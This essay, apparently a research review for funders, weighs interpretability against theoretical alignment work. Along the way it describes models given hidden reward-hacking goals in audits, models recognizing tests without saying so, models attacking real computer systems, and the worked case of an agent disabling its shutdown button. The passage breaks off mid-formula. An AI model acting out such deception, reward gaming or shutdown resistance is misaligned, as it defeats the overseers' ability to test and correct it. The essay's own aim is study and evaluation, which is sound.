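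It wasn't obvious that any program could satisfy the criterion. Consider a statement that is true exactly when its own price is below 50 cents. A trader that bought it below 50 cents and sold it otherwise would always win. Garrabrant and colleagues exclude such traders by requiring that a small change in price cause only a small change in how much a trader buys. A trader that buys at one price and sells at another must then do neither at some price in between. Their algorithm combines the traders into one, taking more of them into account each day, and looks for prices at which the combined trader has no reason to trade. They proved that the resulting reasoner satisfies the criterion, whatever process publishes the theorems.

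Theorists can also set a target in advance and reach it. Since at least 1950, philosophers and computer scientists had been listing properties that a good reasoner should have. Garrabrant and colleagues' "Logical Induction" collected these proposals and showed that formal versions of ten of them follow from a single criterion, which was a large success by the standards of its field.

But a funder could not tell how much closer the result had brought anyone to safe AI. Garrabrant and colleagues call the algorithm impractical. It uses computing power inefficiently and doesn't select which questions to work on, and its guarantees concern the long run, with poor bounds on how long that takes. The criterion doesn't provide a score either. One of their theorems implies that changing a market's prices on any finite number of days doesn't affect whether it satisfies the criterion. A reasoner could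 have absurd beliefs for a million days and still satisfy it, so nobody could show that a system violates the criterion by observing its beliefs for a finite time.

Researchers could have tried to make the algorithm faster or extend it to decision-making, but nobody could say how much faster it had to be, or which failure of a real system it would then prevent. Open Philanthropy therefore had to rely on the opinions of experts, who disagreed about the result.

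### Sparse autoencoders

Sparse autoencoders gave interpretability researchers a score they could calculate every day. Researchers used them to address superposition, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has neurons by using each neuron for several unrelated concepts. If that is right, researchers have to separate the concepts before they can interpret them.

A sparse autoencoder takes a list of activations *x* and assigns a strength *f*<sub>*i*</sub> to each feature in its dictionary, with most strengths equal to zero. It then rebuilds the activations by adding up the feature directions *d*<sub>*i*</sub>, each multiplied by its strength. Leaving out a constant, the reconstruction is *x̂* = Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>*d*<sub>*i*</sub>. In the standard version, training adjusts the autoencoder to minimize

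‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + λ Σ *f*<sub>*i*</sub>.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a sparsity penalty, which discourages the autoencoder from using many features at once, and λ sets how much sparsity matters compared with accuracy.

Suppose there are only two activations, 3 and 4, and λ is 1. The dictionary has three directions: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The first two, at strengths 3 and 4, reproduce the activations perfectly with a penalty of 7. The third alone, at strength 5, also reproduces them perfectly, with a penalty of 5. Reducing its strength to 4.5 gives a reconstruction of (2.7, 3.6), with an error of 0.25 and a penalty of 4.5. The total of 4.75 is the lowest possible. The autoencoder therefore describes the activations with a single feature and slightly understates its strength. In practice the dictionary has thousands or millions of directions, which the autoencoder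 also learns during training.

Researchers then report how many features are active on a typical input and how much of the activations the reconstruction misses. In the example, one feature is active and the error is 1% of the activations' squared length. If two autoencoders use equally many features, the one with the smaller error is better by this standard, and anyone with access to the model can check. Researchers also replace a language model's activations with the reconstructions and measure how much worse the model predicts text. Another common score measures how well a short description of a feature predicts when it will be active.

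Early interpretability results were exciting. Astral Codex Ten's *The Story So Far* recalls that researchers found a feature for "God" in an artificially simple model with 512 neurons, and that the field then received tens of millions of dollars. Google DeepMind's interpretability team made sparse autoencoders its priority. In an early progress update, the team said its two main goals were to scale them to larger models and to do more basic research on them.

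None of these scores measured whether a sparse autoencoder could help detect a dangerous model. An autoencoder could score very well and still discard the information an overseer needs, if that information makes up only a tiny part of the activations.

### Did better scores mean more useful tools?

Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, later said the team learned little in the first half of 2024, when it was trying to improve such scores. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* (2025), he calls the metrics "pretty mediocre" and says the team made more progress once it asked what it could do with the technique.

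One task in *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) was detecting harmful intent in users' prompts. Some of the prompts contained jailbreaks, which are tricks for getting a model to ignore its safety training. The team left some kinds of jailbreak out of the training examples to see whether the detectors would recognize unfamiliar ones. It expected sparse autoencoders to do well on this test, because a detector built from a few meaningful features should be less likely to depend on accidental patterns in the examples. The baseline was a linear probe on the raw activations.

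The linear probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar jailbreaks. A detector using one autoencoder feature couldn't fit even the training examples. With about 20 features, it worked on familiar kinds of prompt but did distinctly worse than the probe on new ones. Training the autoencoder on chat data closed only about half of the gap. Linear probes also did worse on the autoencoder's reconstructions than on the original activations, which suggests that the autoencoder had lost information the task required. The team decided to lower the priority of basic research on sparse autoencoders, citing this project and parallel work.

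*Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025), part of that parallel work, made a much broader comparison, using a model's activations to classify text in more than 100 datasets. It concentrated on conditions in which meaningful features ought to help, such as few examples, wrong labels or test data unlike the training data. Classifiers built on sparse autoencoders didn't consistently beat the baselines. The autoencoders also seemed at first to be good at finding misleading patterns and low-quality data, but simpler methods then produced similar results.

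*Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a post about the study, reports that promising results repeatedly disappeared once the researchers tried hard to find a strong baseline. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to win. They also note that newer autoencoders had better reconstruction scores for a given number of active features, but warn that those scores may be a poor proxy for performance on the tasks people care about.

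The two studies aren't fully independent, because Nanda and Senthooran Rajamanoharan worked on both. Both also tested sparse autoencoders only on finding known concepts with labeled examples, which is the task linear probes are designed for. Nanda thinks sparse autoencoders are still "pretty great" at suggesting explanations that nobody expected, and the negative results are only weak evidence about that use. They are strong evidence against using sparse autoencoders as detectors, and show that several years of better reconstruction scores had not made them competitive at detection.

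### The pragmatic turn

In December 2025 the DeepMind team announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels, Conmy and colleagues, 2025) that over the previous year it had shifted its overall approach from ambitious reverse engineering to problems that people must solve for advanced AI to go well. Since the most advanced systems don't exist yet, the team picks proxy tasks that resemble the real problems and can be measured on current models. It first tries prompting, simple probes and reading the model's written reasoning, and develops a new method only when those fail.

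The team still does exploratory research, but Nanda says it aims to check after two weeks whether the work has produced anything useful, preferably by finding a task on which a new idea improves performance. If it hasn't, the researchers try something else.

Anthropic's interpretability team followed a year later. Its main goal used to be to understand models fully by breaking them down into interpretable components, according to Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 3, 2026). The team now favors research likely to affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, although it continues some basic science.

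One reason for the change at Anthropic is that newer models do more of their thinking without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra harder to monitor than that of an earlier model. When researchers can learn less from what a model writes, they have more need to examine its activations. Anthropic also wants to know why its models have misbehaved, in some cases by attacking real people's computer systems. The change at Anthropic therefore partly reflects demand for interpretability. Lindsey doesn't attribute it to failed benchmarks, whereas the change at DeepMind owed more to disappointment with a method.

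### Has interpretability helped in safety tests?

In August 2025, Christopher Potts, a Stanford researcher who works on interpretability and strongly supports it, could not name a case where it had succeeded in improving safety. His example in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research* (2025) was GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that had become extremely sycophantic. People noticed the problem from the model's behavior, and OpenAI fixed it by changing the later stages of training and the model's instructions. As far as is publicly known, nobody discovered or explained the problem by examining circuits or activations. Potts wrote that someone whose livelihood depended on judging a model's risks should rely mainly on extensive adversarial testing, and invest in interpretability for the time when such tests begin to fail.

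Some evidence already supported the other side. In *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) trained a model to have a hidden goal and asked four teams to find it. The goal was to do whatever the model believed would score highly with reward models, the automated judges that rate outputs during training. The researchers first taught the model about supposed flaws in reward models, such as giving higher scores to recipes that included chocolate, even where it didn't belong. They then rewarded the model for exploiting some of these flaws, and it began to exploit others too.

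Three of the four teams found the goal. They had the model's weights and training data, and their methods included sparse autoencoders, attempts to provoke revealing behavior and searches of the data. The fourth team could only send prompts to the model, and failed. This shows that access to more than a model's outputs can help a lot. How much interpretability contributed is less clear, because an ordinary search of the training data by meaning was also effective. Arb Research's catalog entry *Pragmatic interpretability* (2025) lists the audit among that agenda's outputs and estimates that 30–60 full-time researchers work on the agenda.

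The next example came from a real release, Claude Sonnet 4.5. The model appeared never to misbehave in Anthropic's tests, but according to Nanda it had become much better than earlier models at recognizing tests. The researchers compared its activations on a prompt about being in a test with those on a prompt about talking to a real user. Subtracting the difference seemed to stop the model from recognizing tests, so they could rerun them. Nanda calls the method incredibly stupid and the work impactful, and says ambitious reverse engineering contributed basically nothing.

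This is a better example than the audit because the researchers used interpretability to fix a specific defect in a safety test. More realistic tests might have achieved something similar, but they become harder to write as models get better at detecting small differences.

Anthropic has since developed a more elaborate tool, and Subhash Kantamneni, who led the negative study of sparse autoencoders, is one of its main developers. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) use two copies of a language model. One turns a list of activations into a written description, and the other tries to recover the activations from the description alone. They train the pair to recover the activations as accurately as possible. The tool produces ordinary sentences, whereas a sparse autoencoder produces a list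 of features that trained researchers still have to interpret. For example, when Claude Opus 4.6 was completing a couplet, the description showed it planning to end the line with "rabbit", according to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders*.

Anthropic used the tool in its pre-release audit of Opus 4.6 and found cases in which the model believed it was being tested but didn't say so. The researchers checked their findings with other methods. On a benchmark that asks AI agents to investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with the tool did better than the baselines. They could succeed even without the model's training data, which matters because searching training data had been such a good alternative in the 2025 audit.

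The descriptions can also be wrong. Training rewards a description when the activations can be recovered from it, even if some of its sentences are false. *What Claude Thinks But Doesn't Say*, a commentary on the tool, notes that descriptions sometimes contain false claims and depend on which layer the researchers examine. In some examples, though, Anthropic edited a description and the model's output changed, which is evidence that the description captured something the model used. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects that nobody can trace which part of the activations led to a given sentence, so the tool might invent the thoughts an overseer is trying to monitor.

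These cases answer Potts's 2025 complaint. Researchers now use interpretability to find things about released models that the models' answers don't reveal. However, Anthropic produced most of this evidence about its own models, and auditors had planted the problems in two of the four cases. Planted flaws are useful because researchers know what there is to find, but a goal trained into a model in a few steps may be easier to find than one that emerged gradually. The evidence would be stronger if outside auditors used these tools to find a serious, unplanned problem that a well-funded team without them had missed.

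### Were individual neurons readable all along?

In October 2026 Nick Cammarata of the interpretability company Goodfire challenged the reason for building sparse autoencoders. *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, by Cammarata, argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and that most neurons are understandable as they are. The best-known example of a neuron that seemed to respond to unrelated things came from an early image model and responded to both cats and cars. Cammarata now thinks it was detecting a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarized a report in MIT Technology Review.

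For language models, Cammarata counts a neuron's positive and negative activations separately. In a preliminary audit of the open model Qwen3-32B, about 90% of these halves had one main function, about 7% had two related functions, and 2–4% remained unexplained. Earlier results were much lower. In 2023 an Anthropic study of a small model gave the median neuron 0 out of 14 for interpretability, and an OpenAI project that Cammarata had started found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. Cammarata attributes the difference to better tools and more modern models, and warns that the 90% figure depends on what counts as a single function.

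Other studies support parts of this argument. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) had already found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that neurons describe a model's computations about as sparsely as sparse autoencoders do. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026), working in a fellowship program at Anthropic, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron responds to text about two seemingly unrelated subjects, the password-cracking program John the Ripper and the Gospels, and adds the name "John" in both cases. Neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the sampled cases.

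*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* also tested whether neurons are useful, which researchers had been slow to do with sparse autoencoders. Neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword or semantic search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labeled examples. They were about as good as trained methods at steering a model, and they helped auditors find hidden behaviors. The detection result resembles DeepMind's from 2025, except that using neurons requires no additional training.

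Readable neurons don't make a large model easy to understand, though. Goodfire's companion study, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), argues that only a model's strongest neurons matter much at any moment. In one model, switching off all but the strongest 320 of the 4,096 neurons in each tested layer raised prediction error by only 2.9%. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) applied the same limit on error to 23 open models. Among the Gemma 3 models, the share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has about 35 times as many neurons as the smallest, so it needed about 20 times as many for each word or piece of a word. Whether this counts as progress depends on whether an auditor cares about the share of neurons needed or the total number.

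According to *Media Monitor*, Potts called Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, said that people understand less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings. Hilton's figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be right, just as someone can know most of the words in a book and still not follow its argument. For safety, auditors mainly need to know how a model will act in untested situations, and testingthewaters (2026) points out in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability* that anticipating such problems was one of mechanistic interpretability's original purposes.

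### Is measurable failure an advantage?

Defenders of interpretability can argue that sparse autoencoders show why funders should prefer research with measurable results. Within about a year, DeepMind's team tested this popular method against a simpler alternative, found that it performed worse, and changed its plans. Nobody could have tested logical induction in the same way. MIRI did eventually decide that its research was going too slowly, but it began to withdraw four years after the logical induction result, and it relied on its own judgment because it had no comparable test.

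This defense is right about DeepMind, but the scores themselves didn't reveal that its autoencoders were uncompetitive as detectors, since reconstruction error kept improving anyway. The team discovered the problem only when it compared the autoencoders with other methods on a task that mattered. A grantmaker who had judged proposals by reconstruction error in 2024 would have drawn the wrong conclusion from precise numbers.

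The rest of the field was slower to change direction. Arb Research's rough estimate of how many people work on sparse coding rose in 2025, the year a leading team reported clear negative results. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* for June 2026 still described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool. Some of this continued interest is reasonable, because the autoencoders may be good for exploration.

Critics can point to an even longer detour. If Cammarata is right, researchers spent about six years trying to untangle networks that were mostly not tangled, and the low scores from 2023 helped convince them that they had no choice. A neuron's score of 0 out of 14 partly reflected the limits of the tools of the time. Measurement also helped expose the mistake, so this isn't an argument against measuring, but it does show that an empirical field can take years to notice that it has measured the wrong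 thing.

Some critics think the pragmatic approach will make this worse. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that when researchers have to beat simple baselines, the work that wins the comparison survives, whether or not it produces any understanding. A commenter on *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* similarly argues that Newton and Darwin could hardly have explained in advance how their theories would change the world. That is a fair objection to requiring every project to pass a short-term test. But it is too permissive to guide funding, because it applies just as well to research that will never lead anywhere, and theorists could use it to defend logical induction.

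Proxy tasks also have to resemble the problems people will face later. A team can measure whether it has found a planted goal in a current model, but it can't yet measure whether the same method would work on a much more capable system that was trying to hide one. An interpretability researcher who reports success on the first task is assuming that the method will carry over to the second, and that assumption becomes less secure the more the two systems differ. The theorists had a similar but much wider gap between their idealized reasoners and real AI systems.

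The record supports a narrower argument for interpretability than the argument from rising scores. Researchers can compare an interpretability tool with the best simple alternative on a real safety problem, and by 2026 a few tools had passed such tests. This helps funders only if someone does the comparison properly, and the people best placed to do it are usually the tool's builders, who hope it will win. Kantamneni and colleagues thought at first that their autoencoders had succeeded, but found otherwise because they kept looking for a stronger baseline after getting a result they liked.

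## Do short timelines count against theoretical research?

Short timelines, meaning estimates that very capable AI will arrive soon, count heavily against research that is useful only once it is finished. They count much less if early results are useful, or if a funder thinks the estimates could easily be wrong. MIRI, which founded agent foundations research, closed its team in that area in 2024 because its leaders no longer expected the work to help in time. AI systems have since begun to prove major theorems, which could speed up theoretical research, though mainly the work of writing proofs.

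### Why did MIRI close the team?

Agent foundations had stopped being MIRI's main project long before the team closed. From 2017 to 2020 the institute focused on a mostly private program with much more engineering. Soares said it aimed to find practical foundations for AI that people could align, without relying on gradient descent, the step-by-step adjustment of weights that trains neural networks. In MIRI's *2020 updates and strategy* (2020), he wrote that this project had "largely failed". Neither he nor Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's co-founder, had enough hope to keep it as their main work, and he didn't know whether to blame the team, the difficulty of the subject or the underlying theory. They lost hope partly because of the project's pace. Soares thought the field was working under a deadline, so researchers should drop a project that was moving too slowly and look for another.

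That program's failure is only weak evidence about agent foundations. In the same update, MIRI named two theoretical results as its most interesting public work of the year. Scott Garrabrant's Cartesian frames describe agency without assuming a fixed boundary between an agent and its environment. Kosoy's infra-Bayesianism is a theory of how to reason when all of one's hypotheses may be false. The agent foundations team stayed the same size in 2021 and 2022, although MIRI did not try to expand it.

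By 2023, artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI as capable as people in all areas, seemed closer. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some people at MIRI had expected. That fall, MIRI polled most of its researchers on when AGI would arrive. The median answer was nine years and the mean was 14.6, with one outlier at 52. Policymakers and the public had also taken warnings about human extinction more seriously than MIRI expected, so it made policy and communications its priorities and sought an international agreement to halt progress toward AI smarter than people. Lisa Thiergart, a staff member, disagreed in a footnote to MIRI's announcement of these priorities. She thought MIRI was better placed to contribute through research, and suggested using its experience with agent foundations to produce theory that could support regulation.

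MIRI announced in its newsletter that the team would leave at the end of June 2024. Soares and Yudkowsky had originally sponsored the team but become increasingly doubtful that such work would produce significant results "within the relevant timeframes". MIRI's leaders had considered giving the researchers a different focus, or letting them raise their own money as an independent group under MIRI's legal umbrella, as AI Impacts had done, but decided to part ways.

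One reader asked why an organization campaigning for a halt would drop research that a halt would give people time to do. A MIRI employee replied that the leaders did not have enough hope in agent foundations in particular, though the employee thought it was good that the research existed. Another reader drafted an open letter against the closure but never published it. After talking with the team, the reader concluded that the researchers would be better off raising money and choosing their own direction than staying in an organization that expected little from them.

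Soares and Yudkowsky understood the research and had good reason to want it to succeed, so their doubts deserve more weight than those of most outsiders. But they had also given up on competing approaches. Both believed that people should find ways to enhance human cognition before attempting technical alignment. A funder who agreed with them would have no reason to move money from theory to interpretability. It would instead fund efforts to stop AI development, which is the work MIRI chose to pursue.

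### What did the researchers do next?

Garrabrant and others left to work independently. More than a month later, Abram Demski still had no funding. In *Leaving MIRI, Seeking Funding* (2024), he described setting up a page where readers could support his research directly, which he preferred to regularly justifying it in grant applications. He planned to keep working on agent foundations, especially the question of when one intelligence can trust another, including a modified version of itself. He also wanted to work more openly, because he thought MIRI's secrecy had slowed research by depriving it of feedback. A later funding application, *Understanding Trust*, proposed a three-month mentorship for four people in 2025, with weekly talks expected to draw five to ten more people.

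Demski and Kosoy were among the mentors at the first seminar of AFFINE, a network that trains people to work on the foundations of alignment. The seminar brought 30 participants to Czechia for a month in spring 2026. In *AFFINE* (2026), a retrospective, the organizers argue that funders and employers reward work whose value is easy to see. Most training programs also expect results within months. Nobody can reliably find a better framing of the problem that quickly, so newcomers accept an existing one. The organizers told participants that nobody would judge them on output, but at first the participants didn't believe it. One participant recalled that the organizers stopped the event halfway through to tell participants they were focusing far too much on visible results.

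This is a reasonable response to the incentives, but it gives a grantmaker very little evidence. The organizers say they can't measure whether participants learned to think more freely, and they warn against giving much weight to the excellent survey scores. AFFINE has scheduled a second seminar for January and wants to start a longer fellowship. For now it offers theorists a place to meet and learn, which doesn't replace the salaries MIRI used to pay.

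MIRI continued in its new direction in 2026 by launching AI StopWatch, a commentary service on AI news. The service also covers jobs, robots and privacy because MIRI hopes to reach readers who don't yet worry about extinction. Even with the new strategy, MIRI's first fundraiser in six years fell short of its $6 million goal, raising just over $1.8 million plus $1.6 million in matching funds.

### How much difference do timelines make?

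*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* (2025), a post by an undergraduate who followed the field, says AI safety researchers commonly see theory as promising if advanced AI is far away but less relevant if it is close.

Suppose a theoretical program needs 15 years and is worthless unless it finishes before advanced AI arrives. Suppose also that the chance of arrival is the same every year. If there is a 50% chance that advanced AI arrives within *m* years, the chance that it has not arrived after *t* years is 2<sup>−*t*/*m*</sup>. The table compares the program with a project that needs only three years. The last column shows how many times more valuable the finished program must be than the finished project for both to have the same expected value, assuming that they cost the same and are equally likely to succeed if they have enough time.

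| Even chance of advanced AI within | 15-year program finishes in time | 3-year project finishes in time | Value the program needs, relative to the project |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 years | 71% | 93% | 1.3 times |
| 15 years | 50% | 87% | 1.7 times |
| 9 years | 31% | 79% | 2.5 times |
| 2.5 years | 1.6% | 44% | 28 times |

The median timeline in MIRI's 2023 poll was nine years. A 2.5-year timeline would be a strong argument against theoretical research, but a nine-year timeline is only a moderate one, since a successful theory of alignment could easily be worth 2.5 times as much as a successful short project.

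Some researchers now expect advanced AI about that soon. In a summer 2026 interview with the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours, Geoffrey Irving of Resolution said that superintelligence would most likely arrive within two to three years. AI models are already good at tasks whose answers a computer can check. Irving expects companies to produce more and better training data for other tasks, partly with the models' help, until models are good at those too. The interviewer mostly agreed but thought the process might take ten years. Irving said it could, and that he hoped a 10- or 20-year forecast would turn out to be correct.

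That uncertainty matters a great deal for long programs. Suppose a funder thinks the 2.5-year row is 80% likely to be right and the 30-year row 20% likely. The program then has about a 15% chance of finishing in time, roughly ten times its chance if the funder were sure of the short forecast. The finished program would have to be worth about 3.5 times as much as the short project, instead of 28 times. Almost all of the program's expected value comes from the possibility that the short forecast is wrong, so a funder shouldn't plan only for the most likely date.

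### Could a pause or partial results rescue long programs?

A pause in AI development would also give slow research more time. If there were a 10% chance that governments would halt progress for long enough to finish the program, its chance of success in the 2.5-year case would rise from 1.6% to about 11%. But the halt would have to be very long. Irving discusses the possibility of a pause of a few months just before a company trains a dangerous model. Companies could use the time to work on safety, and perhaps to adopt safer training methods that are two to ten times slower. That would be valuable, but it would do almost nothing for a 15-year program. Irving would also like a broader treaty, but he expects progress to continue more slowly under one. Only a halt like the one MIRI wants, which would last until people understood the problem far better, would give such a program enough time.

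The calculation also assumes that an unfinished program is worth nothing, which is often false. If the program produces a result after three years that is worth a tenth of the full program's value, that result accounts for about three quarters of the program's expected value in the 2.5-year case. Funders who expect advanced AI soon should therefore ask theorists what they will have learned in a year or two, even if the program would take much longer to finish.

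Irving's own field has produced a useful partial result. At OpenAI, Beth Barnes ran experiments in which people debated the answers to physics problems in front of a judge who hadn't seen the problems. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument containing a mistake that neither side could find, though the honest debater might suspect one. According to Irving, this problem is easy to model mathematically, but nobody has a good solution. It could affect any method that uses AI systems to help people supervise work they cannot judge themselves, and the leading companies plan to rely on such methods. Knowing about the problem is useful even without a complete theory. However, experiments revealed it first, so it is better evidence for combining theory with experiments than for studying idealized agents alone.

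Resolution's founders hope to combine partial results from several fields. Their launch announcement, published under the organization's former name, Sequent, gives debate between AI systems as an example. Game theorists might prove that a debate has a safe equilibrium, meaning a pair of strategies that neither side gains by changing. That proof is useless if training never leads to the equilibrium, and whether it does is a question for learning theorists. The founders think these researchers should work in one organization, because separate groups that compared ideas every six months could do so only a few times before superintelligence arrived.

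Short timelines weaken the case for some interpretability research too. A project to fully reverse-engineer a leading model has no obvious completion date, and it would have the same numbers in the table as a theoretical program of the same length. Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's interpretability teams have both moved toward work that can help sooner. Short timelines therefore favor probes and other quick tools over slow research of any kind. They favor interpretability over theory only to the extent that interpretability produces useful results faster.

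### What does cheap proof change?

*Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* argued that, contrary to the usual view, short timelines favor theoretical research. It expected AI systems to improve especially fast at mathematics, which would speed up theory more than other alignment research, because a computer can check proofs written in a formal language such as Lean and the results can be used to train the models. The post predicted that models with near-superhuman ability to write such proofs would appear within months, and urged each theorist to prepare 100 to 1,000 questions for them.

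The prediction was too early, but mathematics did change quickly. *Mathematicians in the Age of AI* (Avigad, 2026) reports that by March 2026, AI could prove research-level theorems both in ordinary mathematical prose and in formal languages. That summer, OpenAI used an unreleased model to solve ten problems where mathematicians had made no progress on the main result for at least a decade. The company spent less than $2,000 on each, according to *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (Willison, 2026). Willison points out that OpenAI did not disclose how many other problems it had tried without success. But even with 20 failures for every success, a solution would cost about $42,000, probably less than employing a mathematician for a year.

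Those problems already had exact statements, which many alignment problems lack. *Theoretical Alignment's Second Chance* describes its author's several weeks of learning Lean and reports that nobody had defined most of the necessary objects in it, including Nash equilibria, which are basic to game theory. Other people have since begun to fill this gap. *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians to work on a public collection of open problems and describes a companion library of computer-checked proofs relevant to AI safety. Claude and GPT generated more than 100 pages of the problems, according to a comment by the project's creator in *Mathematicians are feeling the doom* (2026). AI can evidently help pose questions as well as answer them, though a long list of precise questions could still miss the important ones.

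Others in that discussion doubted that more mathematical skill would help much. One thought most problems in agent foundations were either too vague or too hard, such as working out what would follow if a false mathematical statement were true. An agent may need to do this when it considers an action that its own program will not choose. No mathematical object corresponds to the impossible case, so philosophers would first have to decide what properties a good answer should have. A former alignment researcher went further, calling alignment more a conceptual problem than a mathematical one.

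Mathematicians sometimes describe their own work in similar terms. In *The fall of the theorem economy*, Bessis recalls a theorem that was easy to state and prove. The hard part was sensing that such a theorem should exist and finding the concepts to express it. Good definitions can also make later work much easier. The Alignment Project, the UK AI Security Institute's fund, hopes that formalizing the right ideas will open up problems in AI security that now seem intractable, as the concept of entropy did for information theory.

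### Demski's experiment with AI-assisted theory

Demski has tested how far AI can help with agent foundations. In *What comes with cheap math?* (2026), he describes two months of research with Anson Berns and AI models, mostly Claude Opus 4.8. They modeled both people and AI systems as logical inductors, the idealized mathematical reasoners from MIRI's 2016 result, and asked when the people would be justified in trusting the AI.

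The models had become much more useful. *Anti-Slop Interventions?*, which Demski wrote before trying OpenAI's o3 model, said that AI-written proofs were becoming more convincing without becoming correct, which made them worse than useless. With Claude Opus 4.8, he felt for the first time that he could keep making progress, though he couldn't say whether this was faster than working without AI.

Checking the results was harder. Demski asked Claude to verify everything in Lean, but he had not read the Lean proofs or even the formal statements of the theorems. Instead, he asked the models whether the statements matched what they had claimed in English. Several times this revealed large gaps, and he expects there are more. Lean can confirm only that a conclusion follows from its assumptions. A researcher still has to check that the formal statement matches the explanation, that the explanation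 matches the original idea, and that the idea is true of the world. For example, someone could assume that an overseer detects every lie and that an AI system never tells a lie it expects the overseer to detect, then prove that the system will never deceive the overseer. Lean would accept the proof, even though it would not apply to a real overseer who misses lies.

Demski also lists problems that would remain even if every proof were correct. The agents in the model make decisions in a way he considers naive, and the model leaves out self-fulfilling predictions. He was spending weeks rewriting the results in his own words to understand and judge them. He concludes that "human discernment is still a bottleneck".

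How much faster proofs would help therefore depends on how much of their time theorists spend on them. If AI made proving ten times faster and changed nothing else, a 15-year program that would have spent ten years on proofs would take six years, and its chance of finishing in the 2.5-year case would rise from 1.6% to 19%. If the program would have spent five years on proofs, it would take ten and a half years, and the chance would rise to 5%. Soares's account of logical induction suggests that agent foundations may be closer to the second case, because he describes noticing the problem as a bigger achievement than proving the theorems.

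### Can AI choose the definitions too?

Irving expects AI models to become good at judgment as well as proof within a few years. If he is right, the models may eventually choose good definitions themselves. AFFINE's organizers see two difficulties with this: models are improving faster at well-specified problems than at framing problems well, and people struggle to evaluate intellectual work they couldn't have done themselves. A misaligned system could also choose a definition that hides the danger.

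Resolution's experiments could be a second check, because a theory built on the wrong definitions may make predictions that fail on trained networks. The founders acknowledge that their mathematical models will be highly simplified, so an experiment could add confidence even to a formally proven result. They are also not sure that automated research will work in time, because some mistakes are hard to catch when researchers rely on judgment.

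Such checks will help theory about trained networks more than theory about idealized agents, because researchers can rarely test the second kind on an existing system. AI also speeds up interpretability by writing code and running experiments. Irving thinks theory may still gain more from automation because proofs are easy to check, but that advantage is smaller when most of the difficulty is in choosing what to prove.

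One large funder, the British research agency ARIA, has already changed its plans because of AI progress. It had intended its Safeguarded AI program to develop specialized AI systems that would use the program's mathematical tools. ARIA explains in *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general AI systems had advanced so quickly that it would do more good by making the tools broader and more powerful. It is now funding steps that an automated prover does not do. The revised *Safeguarded AI programme thesis* covers which systems people can model formally, and how people and AI can write and review formal descriptions together.

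By making proofs easier to produce, AI may also make theoretical research harder for funders to judge. An elaborate mathematical model used to be some evidence that its author had thought about a problem for a long time. Demski warns that this is no longer true, because AI can now produce impressive mathematics for someone who hasn't. A grantmaker who receives a proposal full of correct theorems will still need someone who can tell whether the definitions are relevant to alignment.

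## Which alignment problems does interpretability leave unsolved?

Interpretability may eventually show people what an AI system is trying to do, but not which goals would be safe. An engineer who could read a system's goals perfectly and rewrite them at will would still have to decide what to write, and nobody fully knows how to specify some requirements that sound simple. The best-studied example is the requirement that an agent let people switch it off.

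### The shutdown problem

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls an agent corrigible if it tolerates or assists its programmers' attempts to correct it. Such an agent lets them alter it or turn it off, and doesn't manipulate or deceive them. It also tends to repair broken safety measures, or at least report them, and it creates new agents only if they are corrigible too. The paper concentrates on an agent with a shutdown button because this small case contains many of the difficulties.

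Suppose an agent values finishing its task at 10 and being shut down at 0. It expects its operators to press the shutdown button with probability one half, and it can disable the button at a penalty of 1. Leaving the button alone has an expected value of 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 = 5, while disabling it has a value of 10 − 1 = 9, so the agent disables it. The agent doesn't need a wish to survive to do this, because a shutdown would keep it from finishing the task. An auditor with a perfect interpretability tool might find only a desire to finish the task, which could look harmless.

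Rewarding the agent for shutting down can keep it from disabling the button, but only if the reward is about the right size. With a reward of 10, leaving the button alone is worth 10 whatever the operators do, and disabling it is worth 9, so the agent leaves it alone. If the reward is below 8, the agent still disables the button. If it is above 12, the agent presses the button itself, even though it loses 1 by doing so. With a reward of 14, waiting is worth 12 and pressing the button is worth 13. The range also narrows as the agent loses less by interfering. If it loses 0.1 instead of 1, the reward must be between 9.8 and 10.2.

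Soares and colleagues proved general versions of both failures. An agent rewarded too much for being shut down could be especially dangerous if it couldn't reach the shutdown button, because it might deliberately do harm to make people press it.

A fixed payment also stops working when the agent's prospects change. If the agent discovers that the finished task will be worth 30, waiting is worth 20 and disabling the button is worth 29. Soares and colleagues therefore examined a payment that adjusts itself, a variation on a technique called utility indifference that their coauthor Stuart Armstrong had developed. Let *N* be the agent's score for its ordinary work, *S* its score for shutting down properly, and *a* the action it takes before it learns whether anyone will press the button. If nobody presses the button, the agent receives *N*. If somebody does, it receives *S* plus a correction:

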